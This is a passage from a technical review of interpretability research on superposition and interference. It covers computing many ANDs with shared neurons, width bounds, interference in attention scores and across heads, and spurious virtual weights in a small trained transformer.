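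Nobody knows the correct features of a real vision model, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of superposition. If superposition makes an image tense, the interference should affect many features at once. They compared images across 20 random units from each of several layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. The images that activated each unit most strongly were nearly all different from one unit to another. The tensest images overlapped much more between units in deeper layers, where features are probably sparser and superposition more likely.

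This is consistent with the superposition explanation but doesn't establish it, because an image that produces large activations throughout a layer would tend to excite and inhibit many units in the next layer even without superposition.

### Computing many ANDs with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues show how a layer can compute far more functions than it has neurons. Their main task, Universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of n on/off features, with at most k of them active. With one neuron per pair, a layer would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

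One construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron therefore responds only if at least two of its features are active. A linear readout computes the AND of features 1 and 2 by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons are connected to both feature 1 and feature 2. The table gives the average readout for different inputs.

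| Active features | Correct AND of 1 and 2 | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The bias removes the most common error. Without it, feature 1 alone would activate all 25 neurons and give a readout of 1. The bias lets feature 1 activate a neuron only if that neuron is also connected to another active feature, which is true of only about one neuron in 20. Averaging over the 25 neurons then dilutes these few false activations.

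The remaining error comes mainly from inputs where exactly one of the two features is active. It falls roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, so quadrupling m roughly halves it. It also grows with k, the number of active features, because each additional one can trigger some of the 25 neurons.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to read them, and each neuron adds up the interference from every feature it is connected to, active or not. With 1,000 features, each neuron adds up about 50 readouts. If the interference in each readout is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.05, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.35. For a fixed k and tolerance, the required width then grows roughly as √n instead of as a power of log n.

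These results are asymptotic, and the hidden factors are large. For separate inputs, the width is of order log⁸ n/ε². Using base-2 logarithms, Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and constant factors ignored, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, which is more than the 500 billion pairs of features.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Successfully reading an AND with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced that AND or that later layers use it.

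### Rounding between layers

To build deep networks, Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction layers. An error-correction layer reads each feature from its noisy input and writes it to a new random set of neurons, with weights of +1 or −1. Since the features are on/off, the correct total at each neuron is a whole number. The layer then rounds each total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function made of ReLUs. One step of the staircase is

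3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)],

which is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3. If the interference at every neuron is less than 1/3, rounding removes all of it.

Two sources of error remain. The new sets of neurons overlap, so reading the features again causes interference of order √(k/m), up to logarithmic factors. Occasionally, three or more active features also share a neuron and push its correct total outside the range from −2 to 2.

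Interference must stay below 1/3, which limits how many features the network can handle. For a fixed k, each neuron collects readout errors from about n/√m features. If these errors have size ε and random signs, their sum is about ε√(n/√m). The previous correction leaves ε at about 1/√m, so the sum stays small only while n is below about m^1.5. A network of width m can therefore emulate a circuit with up to about m^1.5 features per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors, using two layers for each layer of the circuit.

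Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The evidence from trained networks is also limited. Hänni and colleagues cite follow-up experiments on the language model GPT-2 small, in which slightly changing an activation vector hardly affected the output. They consider this weak evidence of error correction.

### Limits on width

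Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the size of networks that compute with superposed features. They counted the tasks that a fixed architecture would need different parameters to perform, such as outputting n on/off features in a different order. There are n! possible orders, so for almost all of them, describing the parameters takes at least log₂(n!) bits, which is roughly n log n. The bound grows at the same rate for computing a chosen list of n pairwise ANDs, even if the network may make mistakes on some inputs.

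For n = 1 million features, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million bits. A layer with a single square weight matrix and 8 bits per parameter needs at least 1,520 neurons to hold that many bits. If the number of layers and the bits per parameter are constant, the width must be at least of order √(n log n). A network with m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features, although the number it can store grows exponentially with m.

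Universal AND needs fewer neurons than this bound but does not contradict it. It is a single fixed task, so the bound's counting argument does not apply to it, and the separate readout weights hold the information that identifies each AND.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that needs only about √n log n neurons, close to the lower bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, √n is 1,000 for a million outputs, compared with 10,000 for Hänni and colleagues' n^(2/3).

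For features that each contribute to only a few outputs, the construction gives every AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs of the AND write to that set, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both are active. The sets overlap, which causes weak false activations, so the next step averages over each set to dilute them. It then writes the results in a new code and applies a threshold that restores exact values. No error passes to the next stage, so a network can stack any number of these stages.

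Features that contribute to many outputs would cause too much interference in output channels, so Adler and Shavit instead give each of these inputs a reusable code, much as Hänni and colleagues do. The basic construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs increases the width by a factor of about k·2^k·log n, where k·2^k is 10,240 at k = 10.

Adler and co-workers later found output channels in small networks trained on AND tasks, so networks can learn at least part of the method through gradient descent.

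### The compressed-computation model

It can be hard to tell whether a trained network computes more functions than it has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a model that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features with 50 ReLU neurons. The trained model had a lower error than a network that computes 50 of the features perfectly and ignores the rest. With active values uniform between −1 and 1, an ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average for that network over all 100 features is 0.0833.

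Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The model embeds its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions and has a residual connection, which adds the input to the output of the neurons. The target is ReLU(x) + x, and the residual connection is supposed to supply the x. But the random directions overlap slightly, so it supplies WᵀWx instead, where W holds the embedding directions. The neurons must therefore produce

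ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WᵀW.

The off-diagonal entries of M are the overlaps with their signs reversed. So part of what the neurons do is cancel linear interference from the embedding, which lowers the loss even if the network computes no additional ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing M. Without M, the model no longer beat the 0.0833 baseline on sparse inputs. A model trained with M returned to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without M. Random matrices also worked, and the advantage grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions where M had its largest effect.

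These tests are strong evidence that the advantage depends on M, although the full mechanism is still unclear. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone beat the baseline but didn't match the trained model. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

### The same task with a fourth-power loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the senior author of the previous study, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they trained 50 ReLU neurons without biases on 100 features, each active with probability 0.02, so about two were active per input. The target was exactly ReLU(x), so M could no longer help.

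With squared error, the network computed half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition. Errors were spread similarly evenly across features for every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8. As in the earlier linear example, the fourth-power loss penalises interference less than dropping features.

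The weights give a better reason than the loss comparison to believe that the network computes in superposition. The comparison alone would be weak evidence, because the new loss penalises dropped features so heavily. Each feature strongly activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is in the sets of 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights to the neurons in its set average 0.34, and its other weights are slightly negative, about −0.02. The output layer reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its set.

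Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then moved the activations caused by one feature from its set of neurons to another feature's set of the same size. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every case. They also built networks with random sets of neurons and only three adjustable weight values. The best of these had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network, but only after they rearranged the sets to reduce overlaps. Without this step, the losses were 1.67 to 1.90 times that of the trained network.

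### Why the outputs are too low

The trained network's outputs are systematically too small. When one feature is active with a positive value x, its output is about 0.81x. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference. An active feature also activates neurons that belong to other features, so some of its signal leaks into their outputs, which should be zero. Reducing all the output weights reduces this leakage but makes the active feature's own output less accurate.

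A simplified calculation shows why this lowers the loss. Suppose one feature has value 1 and leaks an amount g into each of N other outputs. If the network multiplies all outputs by c, the loss is

(1 − c)⁴ + N g⁴ c⁴.

Lowering c slightly below 1 barely raises the first term from zero, while the second term starts falling immediately. The loss is lowest at c = 1/(1 + (N g⁴)^(1/3)). For example, with N = 60 and g = 0.12, this c is about 0.81, and the loss is 46% lower than without attenuation.

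This attenuation reduces every positive value by the same fraction, unlike the shrinkage caused by a negative bias, so it doesn't make an active feature easier to distinguish from leakage.

A later layer would still have to remove that leakage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied only one hidden layer and left open whether a deeper trained network would develop anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

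## How does interference arise in attention, and what limits it?

In attention, interference can distort the scores that determine which tokens a head attends to, and it can mix up behaviours that share the same heads. The softmax limits the distortion by giving low-scoring tokens very little weight. Mixing between heads is harder to establish, because heads' outputs also add and cancel during normal computation.

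An attention layer uses several heads in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and every earlier one. A token's score is the inner product of its key with the query. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output-value (OV) matrix determines what it copies from each token, and the weights determine how much. The layer adds the outputs of all the heads to the residual stream, the activation vector that each layer reads from and writes to.

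### Noise in the scores

If h_q is the activation vector at the current token and h_k the one at an earlier token, the score is h_qᵀW_QK h_k, where the query-key (QK) matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of features. Apart from bias and error terms, the score becomes

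Σ_i Σ_j x_i y_j (W_iᵀW_QK W_j),

where x_i is the value of feature i at the current token and y_j the value of feature j at the earlier one. The factor in brackets is a virtual weight, the effective connection between two features that results from multiplying the matrices on the path between them. If a head should respond to one pair of features, every other active pair with a nonzero virtual weight adds interference to the score.

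Some interference is hard to avoid because queries and keys have few dimensions. Suppose a head has to match many pairs of features, such as "this token is Mary" at the current token with "the previous token was Mary" at an earlier one. The head can give each pair its own direction in the space of queries and keys. If that space has 64 dimensions and the directions are random, the cosine similarities between them have a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 1/8. If the weights give a matching pair a score of 8, features from two different pairs produce a random score with a standard deviation of 1.

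*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that training may produce nearly orthogonal directions of this kind. The paper argues that a head could then attend to more subspaces than its rank, which is at most the number of query-key dimensions.

This noise grows faster with the number of active features than the interference in an ordinary readout does. If k of the head's features are active at each of the two tokens, k² pairs contribute to the score, so the standard deviation is proportional to k, compared with √k for an ordinary readout. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2 when two features are active at each token.

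Splitting features between heads can reduce interference. Suppose four relevant features are active at each token. A single head with 128 dimensions receives 16 contributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.71, for a total standard deviation of 2.8. If two heads with 64 dimensions each read only two of the features at each token, each head receives four contributions with a standard deviation of 1, for a total of 2. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) uses constructions that divide the signal this way to explain why many small heads often work well. Heads that are too small fail because their rank is too low.

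### What the softmax removes

Suppose one token matches the query and has a score of 8, while 999 others have scores that average zero. Without noise, the softmax gives the matching token a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 999), or about 0.75.

Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ lowers this weight even though it raises as many scores as it lowers. A score of 1 has an exponential of 2.72 and a score of −1 has one of 0.37, which average more than 1. Across many tokens, the average exponential is e^(σ²/2), so the matching token's weight is about

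1/(1 + 999e^(σ²/2 − 8)).

The noise therefore has the same effect as reducing the matching token's lead by σ²/2. The matching token's own score is also noisy, as the last two columns of the table show.

| Noise σ | Weight if the match scores 8 | If it scores 8 − σ | If it scores 8 + σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The softmax works like a soft threshold whose position depends on the other tokens. With 999 other tokens, a token needs a score above 6.9 to get more than half the weight without noise, 7.4 with σ = 1 and 8.9 with σ = 2. The threshold also rises with the length of the text. With 9,999 other tokens, a score of 8 gets a weight of only 0.23 even without noise. However, the softmax removes any interference that raises every token's score by the same amount.

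A network can make the threshold sharper by enlarging its query and key weights. When σ = 1, doubling all the scores raises the matching token's score from 8 to 16 and the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 2, which increases the matching token's attention weight from 0.64 to 0.999. This works because the matching token almost always has the highest score. When σ = 2, some unrelated token scores higher about a quarter of the time, and larger query and key weights then make the head attend more strongly to the wrong token.

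No softmax weight is ever exactly zero, because exponentials are always positive. The weights also add up to 1 even when no token matches. With doubled scores and no matching token, the highest-scoring unrelated token typically gets about 8% of the weight. Doubling the scores again raises this to about 40%.

A head can avoid attending to noise by having a default token that scores above the noise but below a real match. If the default token scores 12 in the doubled version, it receives 96% of the weight when nothing matches, and a matching token still receives 98% when one is present. If the head copies nothing from the default token, weak matches produce almost no output, similar to a ReLU with a negative bias. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, point out that heads can implement priorities this way, but leave open how often they do.

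The weight that leaks to unrelated tokens may do less damage than its size suggests. Suppose the head copies an independent random vector of length 1 from each token. At σ = 1 in the original example, 36% of the weight leaks, but the leaked vectors mostly cancel. Their sum has length about 0.02, compared with 0.64 for the correct token's vector. At σ = 2 the lengths are typically about 0.1 and 0.29. The leak then mainly makes the output too weak. But if the unrelated tokens have something in common, such as being in the same language, the leaked vectors add up instead of cancelling.

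### Query-key overlaps in trained heads

In one example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the QK matrix kept two kinds of match largely separate. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Matches between "Mary" and "the token after Mary" contributed to the attention scores, as did matches among the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues did not see strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with the names of aunts and uncles. This is only one prompt, but it fits the idea that training keeps unwanted virtual weights small.

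The QK matrix can also reverse the sign of an overlap. Luger and colleagues studied a head in the same model that attends from a country to places that don't belong with it. They generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream. After subtracting averages, the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47, and for foreign cities' keys it was about zero.

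Some overlap between keys is useful rather than interference. Another head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions among other things, maps several nearly orthogonal features close together in key space. These features all mark some content as relevant, so the overlap lets the head treat different kinds of relevant content alike. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has one general behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples.

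There is still no complete account of attention scores. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce the attention patterns of trained heads with a sparse set of matched query and key features, each reading along one direction. They struggled to reduce the normalised squared error to about 0.25 without using too many features at once. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and these were involved in induction, which means continuing a sequence as it continued earlier in the text. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single-direction features are too simple. Without a good decomposition, it is hard to tell how much of a trained head's score is noise.

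### A toy model of superposition across heads

Attention heads would interfere with each other if a layer implemented more behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour over several heads. Anthropic researchers looked for this in small one-layer transformers trained to learn skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, the next token is C" (*Circuits Updates — May 2023*).

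For example, if 0 occurred earlier, 1 is followed by 4 and 2 is followed by 5. A head that attends from the current token back to the 0 copies the same information in both cases, because its OV matrix receives only the 0. That information doesn't determine whether the next token should be 4 or 5. Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent. When the task had more of these rules than the model had heads, each rule involved at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.

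Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected this interpretation. Two heads can implement a large number of such rules with no loss. One head always attends to the current token and predicts whatever would follow it if 0 had occurred. The other attends to the 0 if there is one, and otherwise to the current token, where it exactly cancels the first head's output.

| Earlier 0? | Current token | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Sum |
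|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | Raises 4 | Nothing | Raises 4 |
| Yes | 2 | Raises 5 | Nothing | Raises 5 |
| No | 1 | Raises 4 | Lowers 4 | No preference |
| No | 2 | Raises 5 | Lowers 5 | No preference |

The cancelling head uses the current token as a default. The two heads together compute a condition that neither could compute alone, and adding more rules doesn't require more heads. The outputs cancel because the task requires it, not because the rules compete for space. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that the example was superposition. In the trained models, though, the heads split the rules between them instead of dividing the work this neatly.

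### Heads with opposite preferences

Another toy task, called OV-coherent, keeps the current token fixed and makes the answer depend on two earlier tokens. Each of the two is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of the ten unordered pairs has its own answer. A head that attends to only one of the two tokens can't determine the answer.

A model with two heads learned to solve the task by using opposite orders of preference. The first head attended to a 2 if the text contained one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the text contains a 3 and a 4. The first head attends to the 3, which means there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4, which means there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads.

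But this task doesn't need two heads either. A single head with at least four dimensions can attend equally to both tokens and add up the points each gives to the possible pairs. A 3 adds 3 points to the pair (3, 3) and 2 points to every other pair that contains a 3, and the same rule applies to the other numbers. For a 3 and a 4, the correct pair gets 4 points and no other gets more than 3. For two 3s, the pair (3, 3) gets 6 points and no other gets more than 4. The learned solution does show that attention to one token can carry information about the rest of the text, since attending to a less preferred token implies that the preferred ones are absent.

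Gated attention blocks are meant to undo this kind of sharing. They have extra heads, and each head multiplies its attention weight for every pair of tokens by a gate between 0 and 1. Unlike a softmax weight, a gate can be exactly zero. The block is trained to reproduce the original layer's output, with a penalty when several heads open their gates for the same pair of tokens.

In one test, a layer with four heads had learned five OV-incoherent rules, four of them each in a single head and the fifth spread across all four heads. A gated block with eight heads put each rule in its own head, and each rule kept working when the other heads were switched off. The test used only toy models, and the method does not separate behaviours that span several layers or heads that attend to different tokens. The test also doesn't show that the original layer had too few heads for the rules, since two would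 have been enough.

### A toy model with the familiar geometry

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closer to the superposition in the ReLU autoencoder. It is trained to imitate five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern A_i and OV matrix O_i, using two heads. The model learns a matrix that mixes the five patterns into two, uses the same matrix to mix the OV matrices, and ends with a ReLU.

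If M_i is the column of the mixing matrix for feature i, multiplying out the two heads gives

Σ_i ‖M_i‖² A_i O_i + Σ_{i≠j} (M_i·M_j) A_i O_j,

where each product A_i O_j stands for copying with feature j's OV matrix from the tokens in feature i's pattern. The first sum is the signal. The second is interference, in which the model attends according to one feature and copies according to another. As in the readout formula, its size depends on the overlaps between vectors, here five vectors in two dimensions. This explains why the learned vectors formed a geometry that strongly resembled the one in the autoencoder.

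Superposition tended to appear only when the OV matrices were sparse. This is probably because sparse matrices affect few of the same outputs, so most of the unwanted products do little harm.

The model shows that attention heads can be in superposition in principle. But it receives the five correct attention patterns as input and can combine them freely, whereas a real head must compute its pattern from queries and keys using a softmax.

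### Features that span several heads

Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in a real transformer by training multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with many sparsely active features. Each feature detects something at an earlier token, moves it to later tokens using a fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it out along one direction.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on individual layers of an 18-layer transformer, then compared them with versions in which each feature could use only one attention head. The single-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often. The researchers call these results a "moderate update" in favour of attention superposition.

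The comparison is inconclusive because features that can combine heads can also use just one, which gives them an advantage from the start. Combining patterns may also help to remove noise. Some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and a softmax can't produce negative attention weights. Subtracting one head's pattern from another's could cancel attention to irrelevant tokens even if each behaviour belonged to a single head.

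Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors (which contain the information that heads copy) from layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. This is good evidence that the two layers represent related information, but it would also happen if both layers carried copies of the same features without interference.

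In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed example of one behaviour spread over several heads. They split the weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces that each read along one direction and write along another. In the second attention layer, one head mostly attended to the previous token, and others did so to a lesser extent. A single piece of the query matrix contributed to this behaviour in all of these heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

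The heads that shared this behaviour mostly seemed to copy information from different parts of the residual stream, so they may work together because a single head can't copy enough, not because several behaviours compete for the same heads. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads they use, and they don't claim to have found it here.

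A head can also have several behaviours without superposition. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. A neuron with three unrelated roles would need other neurons to show which role is active, because it writes along only one direction. A head writes along many directions, so it can use a different one for each behaviour, and later layers can tell them apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head does so. As of May 2026, they still suspected that some attentional features span several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

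### Independent computations with shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies sharing between heads in a setting where the correct computation is known. The transformers learned sequences generated by several independent processes and had to keep a separate prediction up to date for each one. These predictions occupied orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, so they didn't overlap there. The study tested whether each process would also have its own heads.

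Some heads specialised in one process, some worked together on one, and others contributed to several. How they divided the work depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. According to the paper, the task fixes only the total contribution of all the heads to each subspace, so the heads can divide the work in many ways.

Suppose, for example, that two heads attend to the last two tokens, one with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with weights 0.2 and 0.8. Each head's OV matrix can scale the head's output differently in the subspaces of two processes, A and B.

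| | Last token | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1's attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 2's attention | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Process A: 0.5 × head 1 + 0.5 × head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Process B: 1 × head 1 − 0.25 × head 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

Process A receives an equal mixture of both tokens and process B receives only the last one, although neither head has either of these attention patterns. The two processes share both heads without interfering because each reads a different subspace. In process B, the second head also cancels the first head's unwanted attention, which gives an exact zero that a single softmax can't produce.

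To find such patterns, the paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention weights of all heads with what their OV matrices write to a given subspace. The last two rows of the table show this measure for the example. Individual heads can therefore look uninterpretable even when the layer as a whole computes something precisely and without interference.

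## Does interference appear in the weights of a trained language model?

Interference does appear in the weights of a small trained language model. Many of the effective connections between its tokens and features are useless or slightly harmful, but stronger connections usually outweigh them before they can change a prediction.

### How unrelated features become connected

If the features in two layers share dimensions, the virtual weights (effective connections) between them must share dimensions too. Anthropic's May 2023 research updates call this weight superposition.

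Suppose feature l in one layer should affect feature k in the next with an ideal weight A_kl. Let W_l and V_k be the directions of the two features, all of length 1. The network can store every ideal weight in a single matrix, M = Σ_{k,l} A_kl V_k W_lᵀ. The virtual weight from feature j to feature i is then

V_iᵀ M W_j = Σ_{k,l} A_kl (V_i·V_k)(W_l·W_j).

The term with k = i and l = j is the ideal weight A_ij. Every other term is the ideal weight for a different pair of features, multiplied by the overlaps between the two pairs.

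For example, suppose the only ideal weight is a weight of 1 from "Paris" to "France". If "violin" overlaps with "Paris" by 0.3 and "cheese" overlaps with "France" by 0.5, then "violin" gets useless virtual weights of 0.3 to "France" and 0.15 to "cheese".

These leaks add up when there are many ideal weights. If two layers each have 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features in random directions, and each feature has ten ideal weights of size 1, the network has 100,000 ideal weights. The virtual weight between two unrelated features has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so almost 400,000 of the 100 million virtual weights exceed 1 in size by chance, about four times the number of real connections.

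Training can do better than random directions, and some of the sharing between features is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider a network that must double two features. If the features form an antipodal pair, the activation is x_1 − x_2, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. The formula above would add the two ideal weights and give 4. They therefore suspect that combining weights is sometimes closer to taking a maximum than to adding.

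### Real weights agree between training runs

The ReLU autoencoder already contains interference weights. We can view it as a network that computes each feature from itself, so its ideal weights form the identity matrix. Its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The diagonal entries are the real weights, and the off-diagonal entries, which are the overlaps between different features, are interference weights.

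Olah and colleagues trained this model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and an activation probability of 0.02, then trained a second copy from a different random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense because the task determines the real weights, while chance largely determines which features end up close together.

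The researchers had stopped training early because the result looked more like data from a language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer language models, *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a similar pattern in the connections from features to output tokens. This was one of the first hints that real models have interference weights.

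Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference in the weights. The first splits every virtual weight into an ideal part and an interference part, where the ideal part is roughly what training would produce if it could set each virtual weight freely. The second sets whole weights to zero one at a time and classifies each as real if the loss rises, or as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

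The two definitions can classify the same weight differently. In the pentagon with the best biases, each feature's weight to itself is 1.37, compared with 1 in an ideal network. The first definition counts the extra 0.37 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real because the network needs it.

Whether to ignore interference weights depends on the purpose. They affect what the network does, and one hypothesis links them to adversarial examples, but they are not part of the computation that training favoured. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore them, though they are not fully convinced.

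### Why small weights are not always the spurious ones

A simple size threshold can remove interference weights when they are small. To study a harder case, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a random sparse matrix A and trained a network to compute ReLU(Ax − 0.1) for 128 features through 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 entries of A are nonzero. In the trained network, real and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers had to do some searching to find this setup, and its resemblance to real models did not last when they trained the network to convergence.

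In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the model, but could do so reliably only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features. They then learned a score for each virtual weight by repeatedly keeping a random number of the highest-scoring weights and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. These scores separated the real weights from interference much better than weight size or measures based on how often two features are active together.

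Removing the lowest-scoring weights also reduced the loss below the intact network's. So at least some interference weights in this toy model are harmful in combination, which testing weights one at a time can't show.

### Expanding a transformer into virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from a trained language model. The model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

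They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider and more sparsely active network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has 4,096 features. The inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are 4,096 logits, the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying the matrices between these units gives six families of virtual weights:

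| From | To | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and position | Logits | 21.0 |
| Current token and position | Transcoder features | 21.0 |
| Transcoder features | Logits | 16.8 |
| Earlier tokens and positions, through each head | Logits | 83.9 |
| Earlier tokens and positions, through each head | Transcoder features | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores in each head | 104.9 |

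These weights total about 331 million, over 100 times the number of original parameters, so training could not set them all independently. For example, the 21 million weights from the current token and position to the logits all pass through 256 dimensions, so they form a matrix of rank at most 256. Changing one of these weights means changing an embedding that many others depend on.

The virtual weights, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the transformer's output exactly. Turner and colleagues could therefore remove a single virtual weight and measure the effect, although no edit to the original parameters would do the same.

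### A word ending that never occurs

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight therefore makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

This example is convincing partly because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. The input and output are both ordinary tokens, so an imperfect transcoder can't explain the large weight. Turner and colleagues see no reason why the weight would be large if the network could train each virtual weight directly.

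The other paths also produce odd predictions. The direct path, which includes the token's position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". All three score "E" fairly highly, though none ranks it first, and their wrong answers differ. When the model adds the three sets of scores, each set raises the total for "E".

### How the softmax limits the damage

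The softmax makes most spurious contributions harmless when the other paths give the affected tokens low scores. For example, a spurious weight that adds 2 to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4, whatever the other paths do. But if the odds were close to zero, they stay close to zero.

The effect on the loss can be calculated exactly. If a weight adds a to the logit of an incorrect token that ends up with probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by

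log(1 − p(1 − e^(−a))).

For a = 2, the loss falls by about 0.09 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms) if p is 10%, but by only 0.00009 nats if p is 0.01%. Training therefore creates little pressure to correct a spurious weight whose target is already implausible, especially when the correction would disturb useful weights in the same dimensions.

The softmax gives much less protection when the spurious target is plausible in context.

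### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure these effects separately. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with value s to a logit with probability p, it is

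½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over the training text. A large weight can have a low effectiveness if its source is rarely active or if its target is almost never plausible when the source is active.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when that weight is removed. It is positive for a useful weight and negative for a harmful one, which matches the second definition of interference above. Finding its sign takes a lot of data because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

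The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and all the top tokens are plausible upper-case continuations.

Earlier Anthropic work on larger models used statistics about which features are active together. One of these, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), increases the virtual weights between features that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the dataset. Co-activation statistics can also miss inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active together with it. To capture this, Turner and colleagues calculate what the target feature's activation would have been without the weight.

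### Large weights can be real, harmful or misleading

The size of a virtual weight is sometimes a good guide to how helpful it is. For one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights are very helpful, pointing to a Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters.

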